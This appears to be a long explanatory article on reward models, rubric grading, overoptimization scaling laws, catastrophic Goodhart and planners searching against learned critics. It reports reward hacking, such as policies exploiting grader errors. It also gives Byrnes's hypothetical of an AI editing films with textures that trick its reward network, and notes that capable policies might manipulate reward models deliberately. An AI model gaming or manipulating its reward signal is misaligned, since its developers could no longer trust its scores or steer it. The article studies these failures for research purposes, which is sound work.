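The weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and almost none when the prompt is a maths question. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a score that is 40 per cent due to helpfulness and 60 per cent due to length, where anyone could see the problem and change the weights. Making the model readable did not obviously hurt its performance. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional reward model they built it from.

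But most of the attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so a high helpfulness score partly reflected length. The researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each attribute score to bring the correlation to zero on one reference dataset. The adjusted score is $r_i'$ in the formula. The correction works on average for that dataset and may be too strong or too weak for other kinds of prompt.

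A neural network sets the weights in ArmoRM for each prompt, so an observer can print them but can't tell in advance what they will be. The attribute scores are also ordinary learned scores, each a weighted sum of the entries in the same kind of unlabelled vector as before. The "correctness" score is named for what the judges meant to rate, but the network may predict their ratings in some other way.

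Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make a similar complaint about attribute scores and try to build the reward from a language model's internal features instead. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a language model's layers and adds a sparse autoencoder on top. The reward is a weighted sum of the features active at the last token, with weights learned from ordinary preference pairs. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the conventional models in the researchers' comparison but well below the best published score of 84.1.

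Anyone can look up a feature's weight in SARM, and changing the weight changes the model's scores. When the researchers altered the weight of one safety-related feature, scores for good answers to safety prompts rose while other scores hardly changed. The feature names are less reliable, because GPT-4o wrote them from texts that activated each feature. Feature 60427 is labelled "Ethical considerations" and has a positive weight, but one of the three texts printed as evidence for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature labelled "Derogatory and offensive" was active on a mild joke about sausages and on advice about using aliases.

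A better labeller might fix such cases, but the labeller is itself an opaque network. Plain-English explanations of conventional reward models also rely on opaque networks. He and colleagues, for example, had a language model rate their explanations from 0 to 2 on qualities such as whether they described a real difference between the two answers.

### Objectives written as checklists

The most readable alternative is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model checks against each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a policy on medical and scientific questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria with the help of a reference answer, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A grader then decided whether the policy's answer met each one. In the simplest version,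 the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has an essential item worth 1.0 (call an ambulance), an important one worth 0.7 (don't drive yourself) and an optional one worth 0.3 (use plain language). An answer that meets the first and third gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A doctor who disagreed with the rubric could say exactly which item was wrong.

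Developers have adopted rubrics quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their spread to tasks with no checkable answer, and also to mathematics, where they can penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right result. Because the criteria are written in words, developers can also repair them before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes.

An objective made of rubrics can still be too long for anyone to read in full. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, the policy's objective was a collection of about 20,000 rubrics with 7 to 20 items each, or between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria in total. They also tried a short list of general criteria that applied to every prompt. A person could read that list in a minute, but it worked less well because it missed what mattered in particular questions.

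The best results came from a version without fixed weights, in which the grader model was given the whole rubric and produced a single score from 1 to 10, so the items were weighted inside the model. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle, and they leave the choice to developers. A developer who wants the best policy therefore has some reason to leave the weighting to an opaque network.

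Even with fixed weights, the network determines each $c_j$. Readers can agree on what a criterion such as "the answer explains the main risk" means, but the reward depends on what the grader accepts as an explanation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the natural biases of such graders so subtle and entangled that they planted known biases in a grader and studied those.

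### Graders that give reasons

Many graders, called generative reward models, write out their reasons before choosing an answer, and these reasons might show how the grader decides. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared such reasons with those of human experts. They broke the experts' comments into separate points, asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs of answers, and measured the share of those points each model found.

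In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never mentioned the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer. The reasons o3 gave included the exceeded limit and the missing name. The reasons o3-mini gave included the second answer's emoji and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, and none of them matched any of the experts' four points.

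Across the benchmark the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini found almost 50 per cent fewer of the human reasons. The best models found only around 40 per cent. That figure somewhat understates their performance, because the test limited each model to a fixed number of reasons, typically five, while the experts had given up to seven. Training a grader on reasons as well as verdicts raised the share of human reasons it found from 25 to 37 per cent and improved its accuracy. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports gains from a related method that rewards reasons for being valid and for supporting the verdict, without needing human reasons for comparison.

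Poor reasons are a useful warning, since a grader that praises a heading for promising a short answer will probably fail when a long answer has the same heading. Good reasons are weaker evidence, because a model could write what an expert would write and still choose based on something it doesn't mention. Checking for this would take the same kind of edits as with a conventional reward model.

### Are narrower judgements easier to check?

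Defenders of rubrics can accept that the grader is opaque and still argue that its judgements are easier to check. A doctor can check a grader's judgement that an answer recommends calling an ambulance, which nobody can do for a score of 3.7. If each judgement is narrow enough, people can check a sample and learn how often the grader is wrong without knowing how it works.

There is decent evidence that rubrics help graders judge answers. Gunjal and colleagues gave graders of various sizes an answer that practitioners had approved and an altered version of it. Graders of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest gained the most. Rubrics written with reference answers at hand helped more, but those written without them still helped.

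Checking individual items also works in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a panel of three leading language models, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, matched the panel's majority on 92 per cent of items. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model that Gunjal and colleagues had used as their grader, matched it on 83 per cent of medical items and 76 per cent of scientific ones.

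Mahmoud and colleagues also identified three kinds of mistake the graders made. The graders accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answers only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the right ones. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of some 53,000 wrongly credited items. No one can describe a conventional reward model's errors in nearly this much detail, and the detail suggests a remedy for the first kind, which is to split each two-part criterion into two.

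However, a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't carry over to answers from a policy trained against it. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the medical criteria for which GPT-4o-mini, as the grader, had just started giving a policy credit. All three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Developers would need to keep checking the grader during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by having a stronger model regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps.

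Accurate grading doesn't help with anything the rubric leaves out. When the panel's three models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the better grader to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent, finding the trained policy's more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The judges are language models too and could be wrong, but their criticisms fit what the rubrics contain. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 per cent to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something undesirable.

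This imbalance is hard to correct by writing more items. A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer about chest pain, but not every way the answer could mislead. A single item such as "Contains no false statements" would cover many of them, but it isn't a narrow judgement, because a grader would have to check every claim in the answer.

Still, anyone could have counted those items before training and guessed that the policy would learn to write longer answers with more in them. They couldn't have done this with a conventional reward model that had the same preference, because it has no separate items to count.

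## What happens when a policy is trained hard against the score?

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers to a question. A reward model should give them all the same score, but each score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 points, so the top-scoring answer will look exceptional to a developer even though it is no better than the rest. With 1,000 answers, the overestimate grows to about 3.2 points.

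Even when a scorer is unbiased, the answers picked for their high scores tend to be overrated, because the scorer's errors cancel out only over all the answers. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Goodhart's law is a looser and more general version of the idea, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

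Answers usually do differ in quality, so an answer partly deserves its high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much it deserves in the simplest case, where the score $s$ is the answer's true value $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. If both average zero, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

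When quality and error vary equally, answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so a developer who pushes the score up will get less improvement than expected but won't do any damage. With real reward models, pushing the score up can do considerable damage.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To find out when training starts to do harm, researchers need to measure the quality of the policy's answers at many stages. Doing this precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model instead. They took a model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. In each pair of answers, they always recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called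 proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion weights.

Finally, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold reward. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimization.

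Two simple curves described the gold reward well. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant $a$ sets how quickly optimization pays off, and $b$ sets how quickly the errors catch up. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

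$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table below shows the best-of-n curve for invented constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The real proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so the table uses a proxy score that rises by an assumed 1.2 for each unit of $d$.

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn (n) | Proxy score | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
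| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0.00 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, which is 2 here, and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$, which is 4. A developer without a gold reward sees only the proxy score, which doubles between best-of-148 ($d = 2$) and best-of-24-million ($d = 4$) while the answers fall back to the starting model's quality.

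Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula's values beyond 1,000 were therefore predictions rather than fits to existing data.

The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly and peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With the same invented constants, $d$ would be about 20 at the peak, which is a KL divergence of 400 nats, although the fitted constants differ between the two methods. The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A policy at 20 nats may therefore be overoptimized if it came from best-of-n sampling but barely trained if it came from reinforcement learning. Plotting gold reward against proxy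 score instead makes the two methods look much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a slightly higher peak.

### What helped and what didn't

Larger reward models reached a higher peak and declined more slowly after it. The constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of weights, so the researchers could predict the peak for a reward model of a given size. More data helped too, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

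Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion weights did not exploit the reward model noticeably faster than a smaller one. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was also almost the same. They tested only two sizes of policy, so this may not hold for much larger ones.

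Developers include a KL penalty to prevent this problem. Surprisingly, at a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalty made training settle earlier, so stopping early would have given the same benefit. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

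Another limitation of the experiment is that its gold reward is a neural network from the same family as the proxies. The two may well share errors, and a shared error would not lower the gold score. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller, but in practice developers also have to worry about how far the labeller departs from what people want.

### Why the gold reward falls

Independent random errors of the kind in the first formula can't make the gold reward fall, so something else must be wrong with the proxy's scores. Gao and colleagues suggest several possibilities, using an earlier classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate.

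Suppose answers with two or three references are usually better than answers with none, and a reward model has learned to add points for references. A policy optimized against that model may start writing answers with forty references, which people find unreadable. The reward model still adds points because it learned from answers with only a few references. The researchers call this "extremal" Goodhart and think it explains most of the fall. If they are right, the constant $b$ mainly measures how inaccurately a reward model scores unfamiliar answers, and it shrinks in larger reward models because they score those answers more accurately.

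References might also indicate quality without causing it. People who have read a lot about a subject tend to cite what they have read, but adding citations to a poor answer doesn't make its writer better informed. Optimization is largely wasted when it selects for such a feature, as it is when it selects for random error.

A capable policy might also manipulate the reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it.

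### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model, but its policies still get worse under strong optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

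As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Models with loose penalties often peaked a quarter of the way through the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. The reinforcement learning curve from the 2022 experiment fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n curve, so these results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

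A policy trained this way contains an implicit reward equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability for an answer to the starting model's. Christian and colleagues used nearly the same formula to compare Llama with Gemma. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this implicit reward ordered preference pairs correctly. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with the quality of the summaries. They also tried a correction that discourages long answers, which changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting something besides length.

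They give a small example of how this can happen. A prompt has three possible answers. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. DPO's loss depends only on how probable the first answer is under the policy relative to the second. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that writes the third answer almost every time and gives the other two equally small probabilities. With real data, almost all possible answers are, like the third, never compared with anything.

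### How much more data can buy

The 2022 experiment yielded no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated it with newer models and proposed a rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model had 70 billion weights, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

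This peak grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest proxy, a curve of this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm, 80.3 per cent for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for a straight line. The square root of the logarithm fitted clearly better than the plain logarithm only in the tests with larger proxies.

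Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the gain in a simplified model where the answers' true values are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true values, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, the most favourable case, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 per cent, from about 3.8 standard deviations to about 5.2.

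The ceiling also gives a useful rule of thumb for when to stop. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing more than about 13 nats of divergence can't raise the ceiling further, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. That point comes sooner if $p$ is smaller. The rule hasn't been tested on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments approximated such training by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, and the gold scores that the researchers examined weren't quite normally distributed.

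### A reward model that fits the data and fails

Theorists measure the damage from a faulty reward model as regret, which is the true reward of a chosen standard, such as the best possible policy, minus the true reward of the trained policy. A reward model with low training error can still lead to high regret, as with the scorer that valued only length, because the error is averaged over the answers in the training data, while regret depends on the answers the new policy writes.

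*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single prompt and four possible answers. The version here assumes 100 comparisons.

| Answer | How often the starting model writes it | True value | Value in the faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and worthless | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
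| Common and worthless | 49% | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 13 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears in any of the 100 comparisons. If so, the faulty reward model fits the data exactly as well as the correct one, and training may produce either. The faulty one also correctly scores about 99 per cent of the starting model's answers.

Suppose developers train a policy on the faulty reward model with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, and training reaches the optimum. The policy will write the rare worthless answer about 60 per cent of the time. Its average true value will be 0.20, which is lower than the starting model's 0.26 and much lower than the 0.50 it would get by always giving the safe answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it will write the worthless answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

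The KL penalty is too weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. The policy has made the worthless answer about 120 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of 120 is only 4.8. Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

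They chose it because it limits how much worse a reward model can become when the policy changes. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error in the reward model's comparisons of the starting model's answers, then the average error in comparing the new policy's answers with them is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\left(1 + D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)\varepsilon^2}$$

No such guarantee holds for the KL divergence. In the example, giving both penalties a weight of 0.1 cuts the frequency of the rare worthless answer to about 3 per cent and raises the average true value to 0.47. The best-tuned KL penalty alone reaches only about 0.42.

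The combined penalty keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover, so it still doesn't help find rare, excellent answers beyond them. The guarantee also assumes that rewards have a known limit and that the policy network can represent the ideal policy. A developer would still have to choose the penalty's strength, and the best choice depends on quantities they don't know.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

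A policy can also reach a very high score while hardly changing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is possible when a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values get rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the starting model writes an answer that scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers one per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 points with a KL penalty of 0.15 nats. If it instead writes answers that score above a million, it gets the same gain by writing one in every 100,000 answers, and the penalty falls to 0.0003 nats. A policy could get the same gain with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero by choosing answers that are rarer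 and rarer under the starting model.

If the extreme scores come from errors, and true quality has no such extremes, a policy can score highly while its answers are hardly better on average than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think training is more likely to increase both the score and the policy's divergence from the starting model, which might also improve the answers.

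If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the answer's quality, an ideal policy's true value keeps rising as the developer weakens the penalty. To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Meta's Llama. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

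They also used a search program to look for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it one per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. This is fairly reassuring about these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

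Light tails alone don't explain why the policies in the 2022 experiment got worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors depend on how good the answer is. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but often scores mediocre ones much too high or too low. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers, and a stricter cut-off only selects for larger errors. If real errors behave anything like this, the KL penalty can't be the main reason RLHF works as well as it does.

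One remedy for heavy tails is to clip the scores, so that no answer can get more than a fixed maximum. This rules out the catastrophic case but can distort the objective when the true value has extremes. For example, if developers also set a minimum reward for a program that trades shares, it will have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one that already gets the minimum.

### Fresh labels and multiple reward models

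Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at even intervals, so that each version guides the policy over a distance of $d/k$, the final gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

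With the same invented constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, a policy trained to $d = 10$ gains 4.2 with a single reward model and 7.7 with four used in succession. The extra gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $k$, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

The estimate assumes that each new reward model has the same constants as the last and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption. The estimate also implies that fresh labels don't help with the random errors that optimization selects for from the start, since those errors affect $a$. Huang and colleagues add that collecting feedback throughout training is expensive, and impractical in many settings.

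Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. If four models make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores halves the typical error. A more cautious developer can use the lowest score, so that an answer does well only if every model rates it highly. Another variant averages the models' weights to make a single network, which takes no longer to run than any one of them.

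These methods remove only errors that the models don't share. Four reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model are likely to have learned the same errors, and all four will add points for the forty references. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization, but they also cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

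### Accurate on ordinary answers, wrong about the best

A reward model can give its highest scores to answers people dislike, even when tests on ordinary answers suggest that its objective is to produce answers people like. Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs does little to reveal this, because those pairs contain the same kinds of answers as the training pairs.

The mistake matters more the harder someone optimizes against the score. In the invented best-of-n example, "it picks answers people like" is a good forecast when the system chooses among six or 148 answers but a bad one when it chooses among 24 million, even though the reward model is the same. Because the proxy score rises throughout, the developer needs people or a scorer with different faults to check the answers separately.

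An overoptimized policy may also reveal a preference in the reward model that nobody thought to test, because its answers score highly even though they are bad by the developers' standards. A developer could deliberately train a spare copy of the policy for too long and read its answers. This would turn up some high-scoring answers, but a different policy, or the same one trained for longer, might find others that score higher.

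## What happens when a planner searches against a learned critic?

A planner consults its critic before every action, unlike a policy that has finished training. An engineer can see in the code which network supplies the scores, so nobody has to infer from the system's behaviour whether it seeks high scores.

A planner optimizes against the critic's score, so it could show the same decline that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. The decline could also be more sudden, because an operator can make the planner search harder after testing by changing one setting, without retraining.

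A planner has to predict what each plan would lead to and judge the result. In chess, the rules supply the prediction, but a robot usually needs a world model, a network that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and an action. Either the world model or the learned critic can be wrong, and it matters to an observer which one is. When the critic's score is the only statement of the goal, its errors are part of what the system aims at, whereas a system with a faulty world model may have the right goal but fail to reach it.

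### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta's research laboratory, proposed building general-purpose AI around a planner of this kind in a position paper (LeCun, 2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module turns them into a single number for "discomfort". The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest number.

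The cost module has two parts, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and training can't change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or a breach of a built-in rule. The critic is a trainable network that predicts the intrinsic cost still to come, because the world model can look only so far ahead. In a simple version, the cost of a plan that the world model follows for $H$ steps is

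$$C(\text{plan}) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} IC(\hat{s}_t) + V(\hat{s}_H)$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, $IC$ is the intrinsic cost, and $V$ is the critic's estimate of everything after the last step. Suppose a delivery robot can predict ten seconds ahead. Pushing through a crowd has an intrinsic cost of 1 in that time, and the critic expects 6 more. Waiting costs 3, and the critic expects 2 more. The totals are 7 and 5, so the robot waits.

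The critic only forecasts the intrinsic cost, so it can be wrong, as a chess program can be wrong about a rook. After the robot has waited, the actual cost can be compared with the forecast of 2, and training can correct the critic if the forecast was too low. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes the same correction in game-playing programs, which learn from the final result whether they overestimated an earlier position.

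LeCun claims that people could control such systems. The subtitle of his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes machines that reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". He reasons that a planner takes only the actions that best serve its objectives, so whoever sets the objectives controls what it does. The slides for his MIT lecture (LeCun, 2023) include fixed guardrails among these objectives. He contrasts this with language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning.

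Developers can control a planner more directly than a chatbot, because adding a term to the planner's cost function changes its next plan, whereas they have to fine-tune a chatbot and then test whether the change worked. But a term for "someone gets hurt" is useful only if the program can compute it.

LeCun left Meta after a reorganization in 2025 drew his laboratory into short-term work, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Researchers have built small world models, including one LeCun helped develop, and used them to plan in simulated rooms and on simulated robot arms. These planners typically receive a picture of the desired result and score each plan by how closely its predicted ending matches the picture. Scoring plans this way doesn't show how to write an intrinsic cost for treating people well, which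 the safety claim depends on.

### Would the search find the critic's mistakes?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem. Roman Leventov quotes the main objections and answers them in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). (H-JEPA is the name of LeCun's hierarchical design for a world model.)

Byrnes's first objection concerns the intrinsic cost. Nobody knows how to write code that checks whether people are being treated well, so he imagines developers training a network on human-labelled examples and then freezing it. In his example, an AI gets good ratings from this network by watching films of happy people. It then starts editing its own films and finds that certain textures trick the network into giving extremely good ratings.

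His second objection concerns the critic. An AI that can invent new technology can choose from an enormous range of plans, including plans unlike anything in the critic's training. If the critic wrongly gives one of these a very low cost, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find it. People would call this exploiting an error, but nothing in the program would distinguish the plan from an excellent one.

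Errors in a frozen network that defines the objective are harder to repair than errors in a critic. A critic forecasts the intrinsic cost, so it can be corrected when the actual cost turns out to be different. Experience can't correct the frozen network this way, because the network's own output is the standard. Even the critic can be corrected only after the robot has carried out the plan, which may be too late.

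Leventov proposes an Altruism Controller, a module that would record how much of a plan's appeal normally comes from benefits to people and how much from things like power and resources. Saving battery power might reasonably decide how a robot opens a kitchen cabinet, but a plan for the whole day should depend mostly on whether people end the day happy. If a day's plan depended unusually heavily on resources, the controller would make the system plan again. He also suggests adding many more networks to the critic to assess whether each plan shows sound ethics, physics, psychology and so on.

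The controller might catch a plan that neglects people, but it would miss the doctored films, because they appear to benefit people enormously. Extra networks would help only if they didn't share the original critic's mistakes. A commenter on the post added that they would have no idea what code to write, even if one person's opinion settled what counts as sound reasoning. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail and that the design isn't provably safe, though he says the same of RLHF and most other practical approaches.

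LeCun has continued to defend his general position. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design. When Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, according to Crest Africa. LeCun's idea is to hard-wire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails" such as "don't run people over".

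Such guardrails are at best a partial answer to Byrnes. People can understand the rule about running people over, but the robot has to apply it to a predicted state, which is a long list of unlabelled numbers. A network must therefore detect whether the state includes a person in the robot's path. If the network misses people in odd situations, the guardrail won't rule out plans that lead to those situations.

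Both sides of this exchange discussed a machine that nobody has built, but experiments on small planners can at least show whether a search finds a learned score's mistakes often enough to matter.

### A robot arm that left the drawer shut

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, tested this on simulated robots. Two tasks used the running robot HalfCheetah and the one-legged robot Hopper. In three others, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Each task had a hand-written true reward, which the researchers used to grade the results.

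The two researchers started with a policy trained to imitate earlier runs of each task, then trained a small reward model on pairs of short clips, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Crowdworkers had compared the clips of the walking robots. For the arm, a program compared 2,000 pairs per task, with some errors included on purpose. The researchers also compared several hundred pairs without seeing the true rewards.

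At each step, the planner made 256 noisy copies of the policy's plan for the next 20 actions. It worked out where each copy would lead, added up the reward model's scores along the way, and averaged the plans using weights that rose with the score:

$$w_i \propto e^{\hat{J}_i / \lambda}$$

Here $\hat{J}_i$ is the total score of plan $i$, and $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 3, which the researchers call gentle search, a plan that scores one point higher than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At 0.01, which they call hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plan. The robot carried out the first action of the averaged plan, and then the planner planned again. The planner used the simulator itself as its world model, so its predictions were correct.

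The table gives the average true return, with the number of successful runs in brackets for the arm.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 labels from a program | Drawer, 300 labels from a person | Plate, 500 labels from a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
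| Gentle search, learned score | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Hard search, learned score | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

With the true reward, hard search more than doubled HalfCheetah's return and improved on the policy in both arm tasks. Hopper did worse because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the robot often fell over later. Planners use critics partly to avoid this kind of mistake. With a learned score, hard search did worse than gentle search in every column. The worst result came from the human labels, where the return was 76 per cent below that of the planner's starting policy. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although that policy had opened it every time.

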